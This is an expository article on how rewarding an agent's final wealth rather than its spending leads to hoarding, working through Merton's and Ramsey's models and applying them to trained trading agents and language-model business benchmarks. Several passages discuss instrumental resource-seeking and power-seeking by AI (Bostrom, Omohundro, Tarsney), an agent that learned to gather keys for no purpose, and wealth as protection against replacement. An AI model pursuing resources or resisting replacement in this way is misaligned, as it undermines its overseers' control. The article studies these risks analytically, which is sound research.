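# Rewarding final wealth or rewarding spending, and the incentive to hoard

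## Holding money and spending it as two different goals

An agent that manages money can aim to hold as much as possible at the end or to spend well along the way, and the two goals call for different behaviour from the same starting sum. Economists have long studied this difference in people, and *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty* (Merton, 1969) gave the problem a mathematical form that the field still uses. The problem now arises for artificial agents too, because developers train and test many of them on profit or closing balance. An agent rewarded this way has no reason to part with money except to get more of it. One possible remedy is to reward the agent for spending instead.

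Wealth is a stock, a quantity measured at one moment, such as an account balance on 31 December. Spending is a flow, a quantity per unit of time, such as coins per year. An agent's wealth at the end of a year equals its wealth at the start, plus what it earned, minus what it spent.

The horizon is the length of the period over which someone judges the agent, and terminal wealth is what the agent holds when that period ends. A consumption stream is the sequence of amounts that the agent spends for good, each of which earns reward when the agent spends it. A shopkeeper who buys stock has not consumed anything in this sense, because the stock will bring cash back. A computer program does not eat or pay rent, so it has no consumption in the ordinary sense. The equivalent for a program is a payout, which is a transfer of resources out of the agent's control for an approved purpose, such as a grant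 from a fund to an applicant.

Many people care about both what they spend and what they leave behind, their bequest. Merton's objective therefore adds the value of final wealth to the value of lifetime spending. *A Certainty Equivalent Merton Problem* (2021) uses a single positive number to set the weight on final wealth relative to spending. As this weight approaches zero, the objective approaches one that rewards only spending, and as it grows very large, the objective approaches one that rewards only final wealth. *State Dependent Utility* treats rewards from spending, from final wealth and from both as three separate problems because the mathematics differs between them.

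The value of a sum of money need not rise in step with the sum. A utility function assigns a value to each amount, and economists usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds something but less than the unit before. The logarithm is the standard example: going from 10 coins to 20 adds as much value as going from 100 to 200. Relative risk aversion, R, measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls. When the amount doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2 to the power R. With R = 0 a coin is always worth the same, which makes reward linear. R = 1 gives the logarithm, under which an extra coin is worth half as much to an agent with twice as many. (The name comes from gambling, where the same curvature leads a person to refuse a fair bet.)

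Discounting makes later rewards count for less. Economists use a discount rate, rho, which is the rate at which a reward's weight falls per year of delay. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, multiply each reward by a discount factor, delta, once for every step of delay. If delta is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its undiscounted value.

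### A two-period example

Suppose an agent has 100 coins to spend over two periods, and whatever it keeps after the first period grows by 10%. Each coin it spends in the first period lowers its final balance by 1.1 coins, and each coin it spends in the second lowers it by one. If its reward rises with the final balance, the agent spends nothing and ends with 110 coins. This holds even if the reward has diminishing returns, as the logarithm of the balance does.

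Now let the agent earn the logarithm of what it spends in each period, with the two rewards added together and no discounting. If it spends c coins now, it will have 1.1 × (100 − c) later, and it will spend all of that, because coins left over earn nothing. Its total reward is

ln(c) + ln(1.1 × (100 − c)).

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the agent does best by maximizing the product of the two amounts it spends. Spending 40 and then 66 gives a product of 2,640, as does spending 60 and then 44. The best split is 50 now and 55 later, which gives a product of 2,750 and leaves a final balance of zero.

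The growth rate doesn't affect how much the agent spends in the first period, because 10% growth multiplies the product of the two amounts spent by 1.1 however the coins are split. If savings grew by 50% instead, the agent would still spend 50 coins now and would have 75 to spend later. This is a special property of the logarithm. If every coin spent earned the same fixed reward (R = 0), the agent would spend nothing in the first period and 110 coins in the second, because waiting gives it more coins to spend. A reward for spending can therefore produce an agent that holds its money for most of the horizon.

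Discounting shifts spending toward the present. With delta at 0.9, the agent spends about 52.6 coins now and 52.1 later. Rewarding a bequest has the opposite effect. If the agent also earns the logarithm of whatever remains at the end, with the same weight as one period's spending, it spends 33.3 coins now and 36.7 in the second period, and leaves 36.7. The bequest acts as a third period of spending, so its weight, epsilon, can be measured in years of spending. The same pattern appears in Merton's continuous-time solution for logarithmic reward without discounting, where the agent's spending rate equals its wealth divided by the sum of the years remaining and epsilon.

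### Acquiring, investing and hoarding

The word "accumulation" can refer to three different kinds of behaviour. An agent that manages a charity's grant fund acquires money when it brings in more donations. It invests when it puts money into something that will pay for more grants later, such as bonds or a fundraising campaign. It may also leave money in the account while eligible applicants go without. "Hoarding" here means only this third behaviour, in which the agent keeps resources that its assigned purpose gives it reason to spend.

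These behaviours can occur separately. The agent that spends 50 coins now and 55 later invests half its wealth for a period and hoards none of it. A miser on a fixed pension hoards without acquiring anything beyond the pension. Whether keeping money counts as hoarding also depends on the assigned purpose, so a trust set up to preserve capital for a century is not hoarding when it does so.

An observer often sees only a balance, and a large one may be a hoard or a reserve against uncertain future costs, which economists call precautionary saving. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has language models manage a simulated football club, and its measure of the club's net worth counts cash above three times the annual wage bill at only 0.3 of its face value. This "anti-hoarding discount" is easy to apply, but it depends on a judgment about how large a reserve such a club needs, and a different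 organisation would need a different number.

### Why the question arises for AI

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025) gives the textbook definition, in which the agent learns to maximise cumulative reward over time. The rule that assigns the reward is called the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (2025) states that this function defines the agent's goal. Whoever writes the rule decides whether the agent is rewarded for the money it holds or the money it spends.

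Trading programs are usually rewarded for increasing the wealth they hold. *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) describes three years of competitions in which most tasks rewarded the change in total asset value, meaning cash plus shares at market prices. In its worked example, an agent holds 10 shares priced at $200 and buys 5 more for $1,000. The price then rises to $201. Cash has fallen by $1,000 and the shareholding has grown from $2,000 to $3,015, so the reward is 15. The purchase itself did not change the total, because it only turned cash into shares. Without discounting, these rewards add up to final value minus starting value, so the agent is rewarded for its final wealth in instalments. The agent can only buy, sell or hold, so it cannot pay money out, and its training could not teach it when to do so.

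Language-model agents, programs in which a text-generating model also takes actions such as placing orders, are increasingly graded on similar measures. *AutoVend* (2026), which surveys business simulations for such agents, describes performance in the longer ones as an accumulated economic result rather than the completion of a task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) scores the operator of a simulated vending machine on net worth: cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at wholesale price. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) grades the head of a simulated start-up on cash alone after 500 days, and *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) grades a wholesale buyer on the change in the value of the business over 90 days. None of these grades gives credit for money that goes to an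 owner or a cause. Backlund and Petersson remark that their test also measures the ability to acquire capital, which many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require.

A training reward is used to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while a test grade or a goal stated in a prompt leaves them as they were. A model that keeps cash because its prompt asks for a high closing balance may only be following instructions, and a new prompt might change its behaviour. If training has built the habit into the weights, it could carry over to tasks with other instructions. Some developers do train models on commercial results. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller model learned from a reward that combined keeping to its constraints with extracting surplus from buyers.

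Money is also useful to agents whose reward has nothing to do with money. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro illustrated this with a chess robot in Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so its goal of playing chess gives it subgoals of acquiring both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some intermediate aims would help achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's examples include acquiring resources, self-preservation and better technology.

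Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may not limit an agent's pursuit of resources. An agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could use further resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get resources and has nothing better to do, diminishing returns alone never give it a reason to stop. Bostrom also describes cases where acquiring more is not worthwhile, such as when an agent cannot easily get resources or turn them into something useful, or when competitors have already taken what was within reach.

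This argument supports acquiring and investing money much better than it supports hoarding it. Resources that are only a means to a goal do nothing for that goal until the agent uses them. An agent rewarded for its final wealth, however, has reason to keep its money to the last day. Rewarding payouts instead of balances removes this reason to hoard, but the agent still has an instrumental reason to acquire money, since it must have money before it can pay any out.

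Researchers dispute how strongly the instrumental argument predicts behaviour. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that money would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. This objection seems weaker for an agent rewarded only for its closing balance, since nothing else in the reward competes with money. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests the idea formally by asking what an agent with randomly drawn final goals would probably do. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power, which includes resources, is useful for most goals. But the thesis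 predicts little in the many situations where nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is far from the situation of an agent running a shop or a grant fund.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment directly relevant to rewards for spending, in which Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. In new surroundings where keys were plentiful, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Training it to use keys had still produced an agent that gathered them for no purpose. Thorstad doubts that current language models would make this mistake, and reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, called the strategy counterproductive when asked. But a sensible answer is weak evidence of how a model will act. In the simulated wholesale business, Bansal and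 colleagues found that models often wrote down a relevant diagnosis but did not change their purchases in time.

Developers can keep a trained agent from hoarding by rewarding its payouts instead of its balance only if three conditions hold. Spending must be the policy that earns the most under the new reward, training must produce an agent that follows that policy, and the agent must keep spending when its circumstances differ from those of its training.

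The discussion starts with economic theory, which bears on the first of these conditions. The theory covers Merton's predictions, the cases in which a reward for spending still leads to saving, and the signals that reward an agent for keeping money. Evidence about people comes next, drawn from household saving and from organisations whose pay or legal rules favour payouts. People differ from programs in many ways, but they have faced such incentives for decades with real money. The later evidence about artificial agents comes from small reinforcement-learning systems that learn to save and spend, language models in simulated businesses and towns, and attempts to train language models to value extra resources less.

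## What Merton's model predicts under each objective

Merton's model describes an agent that starts with a sum of money, earns no wage and manages the money for a fixed number of years. At every moment the agent chooses how fast to spend and how to split the rest between a safe asset and a risky one. Its spending rate depends heavily on whether it is rewarded for spending or for final wealth. Under Merton's assumptions, the split between the two assets is the same in both cases.

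Lakner and Nygren described the trade-off between spending and final wealth as a compromise between "living well" and "becoming rich", according to *Optimal life-cycle consumption and investment decisions under age-dependent risk preferences* (Lichtenstern, Shevchenko and Zagst, 2019).

### The budget equation

The model describes the agent's finances with six symbols:

- W is the agent's current wealth, in coins.
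- C is how fast it spends, in coins per year.
- r is the yearly return on the safe asset.
- μ (mu) is the average yearly return on the risky asset.
- σ (sigma) is the volatility of the risky asset, meaning the typical size of its random swings over a year.
- s is the share of wealth that the agent holds in the risky asset.

For a person, C is the money withdrawn to live on. In *Framework for asset-liability management with fixed-term securities*, Havrylenko (2025) interprets C for an institution as the rate at which it pays dividends and covers its operating costs. For an artificial agent, C would be the rate of payouts.

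Over a short time of h years, the expected change in wealth is

[(r + s(μ − r))W − C] × h.

The term r + s(μ − r) is the average return on the whole portfolio. Suppose the agent has 100 coins, half in a risky asset that returns 7% a year on average and half in a safe one that returns 2%. The portfolio earns 4.5 coins a year on average, so an agent that spends 4 coins a year gains half a coin a year on average.

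The actual change differs from this average because the risky asset's price moves at random. The variance of the change is s²σ²W²h, so the typical random movement is sσW√h. Over a hundredth of a year, the expected change is a hundredth of its yearly size, but the typical random movement is still a tenth of its yearly size. Random movement therefore outweighs the trend over short periods, and the agent has to allow for it even when planning only a moment ahead. Merton lets h shrink towards zero, so the agent adjusts its plan continuously.

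### The objective

The agent maximises the expected value of

∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) U(C) dt + B(W(T)).

The integral adds up the reward from spending between the start and the horizon, T. U(C) is the reward per year from spending at rate C, and e^(−ρt) gives later rewards less weight, where ρ (rho) is the discount rate. The bequest function, B, is the reward for final wealth.

Merton solves the problem for rewards with constant relative risk aversion, R:

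U(C) = C^(1−R) / (1 − R), and

B(W(T)) = ε^R × e^(−ρT) × W(T)^(1−R) / (1 − R).

When R = 1, the logarithm replaces the power. When R is above 1, U is negative and rises towards zero as spending grows. The negative values don't matter, because the agent only compares plans.

The bequest weight, ε (epsilon), is raised to the power R so that it can be read in years of spending. With R = 2, a weight of 20 years multiplies the value of final wealth by 400. *A Certainty Equivalent Merton Problem* puts the multiplier itself into the objective, and it is easy to confuse the multiplier with the weight in years. Raising the multiplier from 100 to 400 only doubles the weight, from 10 to 20 years.

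Merton introduced the bequest mostly for mathematical convenience and used an ε close to zero to represent no bequest. According to a footnote, the solution keeps the same form for a weight of any size, which makes it possible to compare objectives by varying ε. Merton also warns there that a bequest function with a different shape from U would make the agent's decisions depend on its age in further ways.

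### The Bellman equation

Let J(W, t) be the highest expected reward that an agent with wealth W can still collect from time t onwards. The best plan for the whole period must also be the best plan from any later moment, whatever has happened by then. J therefore equals the reward from the next short interval plus the expected value of J at the end of it, provided the agent chooses C and s well:

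J(W, t) = max { e^(−ρt) U(C) h + E[J(W + change in W, t + h)] }.

Merton expands the last term as a series, inserts the mean and variance of the change in wealth, subtracts J from both sides, divides by h and lets h go to zero. The result is the Bellman equation:

0 = max { e^(−ρt) U(C) + J_t + J_W [(r + s(μ − r))W − C] + ½ J_WW s²σ²W² }.

J_t is the rate at which J changes over time with wealth held fixed. J_W is the marginal value of wealth, or how much one more coin would add to the agent's future reward. J_WW is the rate at which this marginal value changes as wealth grows. It is negative because each extra coin adds less than the one before, so the last term is a penalty for risk that grows with the square of the risky share.

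Spending appears twice in the equation. It earns reward through U(C), and it lowers wealth, which costs J_W per coin. The two effects balance when

e^(−ρt) U′(C) = J_W,

where U′(C) is the reward from spending slightly faster. In other words, the agent spends up to the point where another coin spent earns exactly as much as another coin kept. If spending earned more, the agent would do better to spend faster, and diminishing returns would then close the gap.

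The same procedure for the risky share gives

s = [(μ − r)/σ²] × [J_W / (−J_WW × W)].

The first bracket compares the extra return on the risky asset with its risk. The second is the inverse of J's relative risk aversion, so it measures how well the agent tolerates swings in its wealth.

### The solution

Getting a number from either condition requires knowing J. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2021), in *An elementary approach to the Merton problem*, use a scaling argument to guess J's form. An agent that starts with twice as much money can double every amount in its plan, and with constant R the doubled plan is still the best one. The best rate of spending at any date is therefore a fixed fraction of wealth.

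Let A(t) be wealth divided by spending, W/C. It is the number of years the money would last at the current rate of spending if it earned nothing. Merton's trial solution amounts to

J = e^(−ρt) × A(t)^R × W^(1−R) / (1 − R).

With this J, the spending condition gives C = W/A, as it should. The relative risk aversion of J is simply R, so the risky share is

s = (μ − r) / (Rσ²).

This formula contains neither time nor wealth, and it doesn't contain ε. Substituting everything back into the Bellman equation leaves an equation for A alone:

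rate of change of A = νA − 1, with A(T) = ε.

The constant ν (nu) collects the effects of discounting and investment returns:

ν = [ρ − (1 − R)(r + (μ − r)²/(2Rσ²))] / R.

The expression that multiplies (1 − R) is a return minus a deduction for risk. *A Certainty Equivalent Merton Problem* shows that an agent planning for this certain return would choose the same policy as an agent facing the random market. The deduction, which grows with the portfolio's risk and with R, makes the plan pessimistic.

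Solving for A and turning it upside down gives the spending rate, which is spending per year as a share of current wealth:

C/W = ν / (1 + (νε − 1) e^(ν(t−T))).

At the horizon, t equals T and the exponential equals 1, so the denominator is νε and the spending rate is 1/ε. An agent with a bequest weight of 20 years therefore spends at a rate of 5% of its wealth per year when the period ends. If ν is zero, the formula becomes 1/(T − t + ε), as it does for logarithmic reward without discounting.

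With no bequest and an unlimited horizon, the spending rate settles at ν. Merton uses this case to examine how the agent responds to better returns. Higher returns make the agent richer, which favours spending more now, but they also increase the gain from waiting. An extra percentage point on the portfolio's average return raises the spending rate by half a point when R = 2 and lowers it by a full point when R = 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel.

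Merton's method finds a candidate for the best plan, but proving that no other plan does better takes more work. Many later proofs limited the values of R or the strategies open to the agent, for example by capping the risky share. Herdegen and colleagues give a short proof for the unlimited horizon that avoids these restrictions and covers every case with ν above zero. When ν is zero or negative, the unlimited-horizon problem has no meaningful solution, because the agent can make its total reward arbitrarily large if R is below 1, and every plan scores minus infinity if R is above 1. Merton's formula for a finite horizon holds for any ν.

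### Spending everything by the horizon

If ε is zero, the formula for the spending rate at the horizon divides by zero. Merton concludes that this follows from the agent's problem and is not a flaw in the mathematics. Money left over at time T earns the agent no reward, so the best plan runs wealth down to exactly zero. An agent that spent at most some fixed fraction of its wealth per year would never reach zero, because its spending would shrink along with its wealth. The fraction therefore has to grow without limit as the horizon approaches.

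The number of coins spent per year stays finite because the spending rate applies to a shrinking balance. Suppose an agent has 100 coins, 30 years, no bequest and R = 2, with r at 2%, μ at 7%, σ at 20% and ρ at 4%. It starts by spending 5.6 coins a year. After 10 years it has 89 coins left on average and spends 6.4 a year, and after 20 years it has 61 and spends 7.3. With one year to go, its spending rate has risen to 102% of wealth per year, but it has only about 8.1 coins left, so it spends 8.2 coins a year, less than 50% more than at the start.

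An agent rewarded only for spending therefore doesn't empty its account early. In this example, it still holds most of its money after two thirds of the period. An overseer who checked the balance after 10 years would find it only 11% lower on average, although the agent was following the best plan for spending it all.

With a longer horizon, the same agent would first build up its wealth. Its expected wealth grows whenever the average return on its portfolio, here 5.125% a year, exceeds its spending rate. The spending rate rises over time, so wealth can grow early and shrink later. Economists call this "hump saving". Merton shows that it can happen to an agent with no wage, although economists usually explain it by a working life followed by retirement.

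In the example, the spending rate of an agent with no bequest rises above the portfolio return when 35.4 years remain. An agent with a 30-year horizon starts past that point, so its expected wealth only falls. An agent with a 60-year horizon would start by spending 4.2% of its wealth a year, and its expected wealth would rise for 24.6 years, to a peak about 15% above the starting sum.

Spending also tends to grow over the period, by 1.3% a year on average in the example. Nielsen (2025), in *Martingale consumption*, finds this pattern somewhat at odds with what people seem to want from their savings, and proposes a rule that keeps expected future spending equal to current spending. Under this rule, the agent in the example would start at 6.5 coins a year instead of 5.6. Merton's agent would spend the same way if its discount rate were about 6.7% instead of 4%.

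### Rewarding only final wealth

If only final wealth earns reward, the U(C) term drops out of the Bellman equation and spending appears only as −C × J_W. An extra coin always has some value to this agent, so J_W is positive and any spending lowers the total. The best choice of C is therefore zero at every moment until the horizon.

As in the two-period example, diminishing returns make no difference to this. Lichtenstern and colleagues reach the same result by a different mathematical route.

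The condition for the risky share doesn't involve U(C), so the agent still holds (μ − r)/(Rσ²) of its wealth in the risky asset, but it spends nothing. Merton's formula for the spending rate gives the same result in the limit, since the rate falls towards zero at every date as ε grows.

### A worked comparison

With the same figures (r = 2%, μ = 7%, σ = 20%, R = 2, ρ = 4% and T = 30 years), the risky share is 0.05/(2 × 0.04), or 62.5%, and ν is 3.78%. Merton's formulas give the following results, with mean final wealth shown as a multiple of the starting sum.

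| What earns reward | Spending rate at the start | Spending rate at the end | Mean final wealth | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending only (ε = 0) | 5.6% | rises without limit | 0 | 62.5% |
| Spending and a bequest, ε = 20 years | 4.1% | 5.0% | 1.2 | 62.5% |
| Spending and a bequest, ε = 100 years | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0 | 62.5% |
| Final wealth only | 0% | 0% | 4.7 | 62.5% |

A few very lucky runs pull the means somewhat above the typical outcome. The median outcome is 3.7 times the starting sum for the agent that values only final wealth, 2.4 times with a bequest weight of 100 years, and just under the starting sum with a weight of 20 years.

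A weight of 20 years is enough to keep the agent's expected wealth growing throughout the 30 years, even though the agent spends every year and earns reward for doing so. Its spending rate rises from 4.1% to 5.0%, staying below the portfolio's average return of 5.125%. With a weight of 100 years, the spending rate falls as the horizon approaches. The dividing line between rising and falling rates is a weight of 1/ν, about 26 years, at which the agent spends a constant 3.8% a year.

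These numbers are easier to understand if we split the agent's money into two pots, one only for spending and the other only for final wealth. The agent manages each pot as if it were the whole problem, and the two plans together are the best overall plan. Karatzas, Lehoczky and Shreve (1987), in *Optimal portfolio and consumption decisions for a «small investor»*, showed that this method solves the combined problem under very general conditions. Lichtenstern and colleagues give the rule for dividing the starting sum, under which an extra coin must be worth the same in either pot.

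In the example, 17.9 coins set aside at the start pay for 30 years of spending that begins at one coin a year. Counted from the start of the period, a bequest weight of 20 years comes to 6.4 years. The agent therefore divides its money in the ratio 17.9 to 6.4 and puts 26% into the pot for final wealth. With a weight of 100 years, the share is 64%. The agent withdraws nothing from this pot, so over 30 years it grows on average to 4.65 times its initial size. Multiplying 4.65 by 26%, 64% and 100% gives the final wealth in the last three rows of the table.

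The split also shows how a weight on final wealth changes the agent's behavior. The agent sets aside part of its money on the first day and spends the rest on the same plan as an agent with no bequest. In a designed reward, even a moderate term for closing balance therefore acts much like a smaller budget for payouts.

### When the objective also changes risk-taking

The identical figures in the table's last column depend on two assumptions that Merton names. Relative risk aversion has to be constant, so that the agent's attitude to a 10% loss is the same whether it is rich or poor. Price movements also have to be independent of earlier ones, so that past prices can't be used to predict future returns. If good and bad years came in predictable runs, the best risky share could depend on how long the money would stay invested, which differs between an agent that spends and one that waits.

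Merton also solves a case in which R isn't constant. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), the agent's attitude to losing a fixed number of coins doesn't depend on its wealth, so it keeps a fixed number of coins, rather than a fixed share of its wealth, in the risky asset. As the agent grows richer, the risky share falls towards zero and its spending approaches the interest on its wealth. Merton found this a less plausible description of how people behave.

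The separation also holds only if R is the same for spending and for final wealth. Lichtenstern and colleagues show that otherwise the pot for spending and the pot for final wealth each have their own risky share, and the overall share is a weighted average of the two. Suppose R is 2 for spending and 4 for final wealth, with half of the money in each pot. The agent holds 62.5% of the spending pot and 31.25% of the final-wealth pot in the risky asset, or about 47% overall. As it empties the spending pot, the overall share falls towards 31%. When the two values of R differ, changing the weight on final wealth would also change how much risk the agent takes.

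A required minimum has a similar effect. Suppose an agent rewarded for final wealth has 100 coins and must finish with at least 50. At 2% interest, 27.4 coins in the safe asset will grow to 50 in 30 years. In Lichtenstern and colleagues' solution, the agent sets this amount aside and puts the usual 62.5% of the remaining 72.6 coins in the risky asset, which is 45% of its total wealth. If losses bring its wealth close to the amount set aside, the risky share falls towards zero. Havrylenko's model has minimums for both wealth and spending, since an insurance company needs enough assets to meet its liabilities and wants to keep its dividends from falling below an accepted level.

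The separation also fails when some assets can't be sold early, because the objective can then change what the agent invests in as well as how much it saves. Havrylenko lets the investor buy, at the start only, an asset that pays out at the horizon, such as a stake in a private company with a lock-in period. The investor can't borrow against this asset, because its other wealth can't fall below zero. An agent rewarded for final wealth would buy the asset if the return were high enough. An agent rewarded only for spending wouldn't buy it at any return, because the money arrives when the time for spending is over.

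These exceptions matter for predicting an agent's investments, but none of them makes spending worthwhile when only final wealth counts. The prediction of no spending requires only that more final wealth is always better and that spending brings no other benefit, so it is much more robust than the prediction of a constant risky share. Lichtenstern and colleagues built their model partly because the constant share fits people poorly. Many pension savers reduce their risky investments as retirement approaches.

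### What the model leaves out

In Merton's budget equation, money comes in only through investment returns and goes out only through spending. The agent can't work for more money, steal it or persuade anyone to hand it over. Karatzas and colleagues describe the agent in this type of model as one "whose actions cannot affect the market prices". The model leaves out the gains a large trader could make by moving prices and those a company could make by driving out its competitors.

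The model therefore predicts what an agent does with the money it has, but little about how far it would go to get more. It does include an instrumental reason to acquire money, since J_W is positive before the horizon even when ε is zero. If theft were possible and had no downside for the agent, an agent rewarded for spending would therefore gain from it, as would one rewarded for final wealth.

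Money also has no further effects in the model once it is spent. Real payouts can create allies, obligations and influence over recipients, so an agent could give away its money and keep some of the power that came with it. Holding wealth has no side benefits in the model either, such as protecting the agent from being replaced or giving it a say in the rules.

The agent takes the reward rule and the horizon as given. Outside the model, an agent with no bequest weight might want to postpone the end of the period so that it could spread its spending over more years. The end may also come at an unknown date. *A Certainty Equivalent Merton Problem* handles this for a person who may die at any time by multiplying the reward from spending at each date by the probability that the person is still alive. For an agent that its operator might shut down without warning, the risk of shutdown would act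 like a higher discount rate. If the agent got no reward for what it left behind, this risk would usually lead it to spend sooner.

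## When a reward for spending still leads to accumulation

Merton's agent with no bequest motive ends with nothing because its time horizon is finite and leftover money earns no reward. If the end is far away, or there isn't one, the same reward can lead an agent to build up wealth for decades. How much it builds up depends mainly on its discount rate and on how quickly the reward from extra spending shrinks as spending rises. Uncertainty about future costs usually leads it to save more.

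### Patience and the Ramsey rule

When reward is the logarithm of spending and the horizon is unlimited, the best share of wealth to spend each year equals the discount rate, as Groth (2016) shows in *The intertemporal consumption-saving problem in discrete and continuous time*. An agent with a discount rate of 1% spends 1% of its wealth a year, whatever return it earns. If the return is 5%, its wealth grows by about 4% a year. Starting with 100 coins, the agent spends about 160 over the first 50 years and then holds 739.

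Even with a distant end date, the same agent accumulates wealth for most of the period. With a 100-year horizon, it starts by spending 1.6% of its wealth a year. Its wealth grows for 78 years, to about seven times the starting sum, and it spends all of that in the last 22 years.

The general rule behind these numbers comes from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* asked how much of its income a nation should save. Suppose an agent spends one coin less this year and spends the proceeds next year. It gives up the reward from one coin now and gains the reward from 1 + r coins later, which discounting divides by 1 + ρ. On the best plan the loss equals the gain, because otherwise the agent could do better by moving a coin from one year to the other. If r is higher than ρ, the two can be equal only if an extra coin is worth less next year, which means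 the agent must be spending more by then. With a certain return and constant relative risk aversion, spending grows each year at the rate

(r − ρ) / R.

With an unlimited horizon, wealth also grows at this rate. At a 5% return and a 1% discount rate, an agent with R = 2 spends 3% of its wealth a year, so its wealth grows by 2%. An agent with R = 4 spends 4%, so its wealth grows by 1%. A higher R slows the growth, but wealth keeps growing at any value of R as long as the return exceeds the discount rate.

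The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) applies the rule to values that William Nordhaus, William Cline and Nicholas Stern used in their work on climate economics. The return is 5% in each case.

| Economist | R | Discount rate | Share of the return saved | Spending rate | Growth of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1 | 3% | 40% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
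| Cline | 1.5 | 0% | 67% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Stern | 1 | 0.1% | 98% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

The encyclopedia calls the 98% figure "outlandish", especially because the rule requires it no matter how poor the society is. An artificial agent with Stern's values would pay out a thousandth of its wealth each year, so its balance would look much like that of an agent rewarded only for final wealth.

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to give later people's well-being less weight. For an artificial agent, though, developers choose the discount rate, and they can stop wealth from growing by raising that rate to the level of the return. The agent will then also pass up investments that would have paid for more spending later. Developers could also change how the discount rate varies with delay. In *Dynamic Asset Allocation and Consumption under Time-inconsistent Preferences*, Goossens (2018) added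 present bias, an extra preference for immediate reward, to a version of Merton's model. This bias raised the spending rate and left the share of wealth in each asset unchanged.

A required minimum payout has a more limited effect. *A consumption-investment model with state-dependent lower bound constraint on consumption* (2021) models an investor whose required minimum spending rises with wealth. If the investor is patient enough to prefer spending at less than the required rate, the best plan is to spend exactly the minimum at any level of wealth.

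The Ramsey rule also sets only how fast spending grows, not its level. Suppose the logarithmic agent with 100 coins first spends half a coin a year instead of one, then raises its spending by 4% a year. It follows the rule at every moment, but it never touches half of its starting sum or the interest on that half. After 50 years it holds 979 coins, compared with 739 if it had started at one coin a year. An overseer who checked only how fast payouts grow would see 4% in both cases.

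Economists rule out such plans with a transversality condition, which here requires the present value of unspent money to shrink towards zero as the plan goes on. Groth explains that a plan with something left over would amount to "postponing possible consumption forever".

### Linear reward and the lack of a best plan

The simplest way to reward payouts is to give one point per coin, which makes the reward linear (R = 0). The agent then has no reason to spread out its spending and only has to compare how fast money grows with how fast discounting shrinks the reward. Waiting one step multiplies the value of a coin by the discount factor times the growth factor.

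With a discount factor of 0.99 and 2% growth per step, each step of waiting raises a coin's discounted value by about 1% (0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098). In an episode of 100 steps, the best policy is therefore to spend nothing for 99 steps and everything on the last one. By then 100 coins have grown to about 710, and spending them earns 2.6 times the reward of spending the original 100 on the first step, even after discounting.

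With a discount factor of 0.97, the product is 0.989 and the agent spends everything on the first step. The switch comes at about 0.9804, so raising the discount factor from 0.980 to 0.981 makes the agent wait until the end instead of spending at once, and neither setting produces the steady payouts a developer might want.

If the episode has no last step, the patient agent has no best policy. Spending everything at step 1,000 is worse than waiting until step 1,001, which is worse than waiting until step 1,002. But an agent that always waits never spends, so it earns no reward.

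Diminishing returns don't always solve this problem. At a 5% return, a 1% discount rate and R = 0.5, spending should grow by 8% a year under the Ramsey rule, faster than the money can grow. A best plan exists only if the discount rate is above 2.5%. *Optimal consumption under loss-averse multiplicative habit-formation preferences* (2024) avoids such a minimum by rewarding spending relative to a running average of past spending. Spending more today then raises the standard for later, so the agent gains less from increasing its spending without limit.

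The problem can arise even without growth, as shown by an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Gale. Endless generations must share a cake that neither grows nor spoils, and each generation counts equally. Making any unequal division more even improves it, but the only equal division gives everyone nothing.

Some economists compare endless plans by their running totals. One plan overtakes another if its total eventually catches up and never falls behind again. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) uses this test because the lifetime total in its model may not be well defined. But the test doesn't identify a best plan for the patient agent with linear reward, because waiting one step longer always produces a plan that overtakes the previous one.

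### Training with an end date and deployment without one

Developers often train reinforcement-learning agents in episodes with a fixed last step and then deploy them with no end date. The following predictions are inferred from the theory, not from experiments. An agent with linear reward, trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and 2% growth, would learn to spend on the last step. If it learned to recognise that step by some sign that the episode was ending, it might never spend in deployment, because the sign might never appear. If it counted steps instead, it might spend everything at step 100 and have no learned policy for later steps.

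An agent that worked out a new plan for its longer horizon could also save more. *Treating the Future Equally* proves that, in an economy with no discounting of the future, a longer planning horizon means more capital and less consumption at every date. An agent with logarithmic reward and a fairly high discount rate seems safer, because its training would have rewarded some spending at every step.

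Developers could also end training episodes at random. If each step has a 3% chance of being the last, and leftover money earns nothing, a coin kept for another step is worth about 0.98 times as much as a coin spent now (0.97 × 0.99 × 1.02). The agent with linear reward then does best by spending at once. The chance of ending acts as extra discounting, so it also discourages useful investment.

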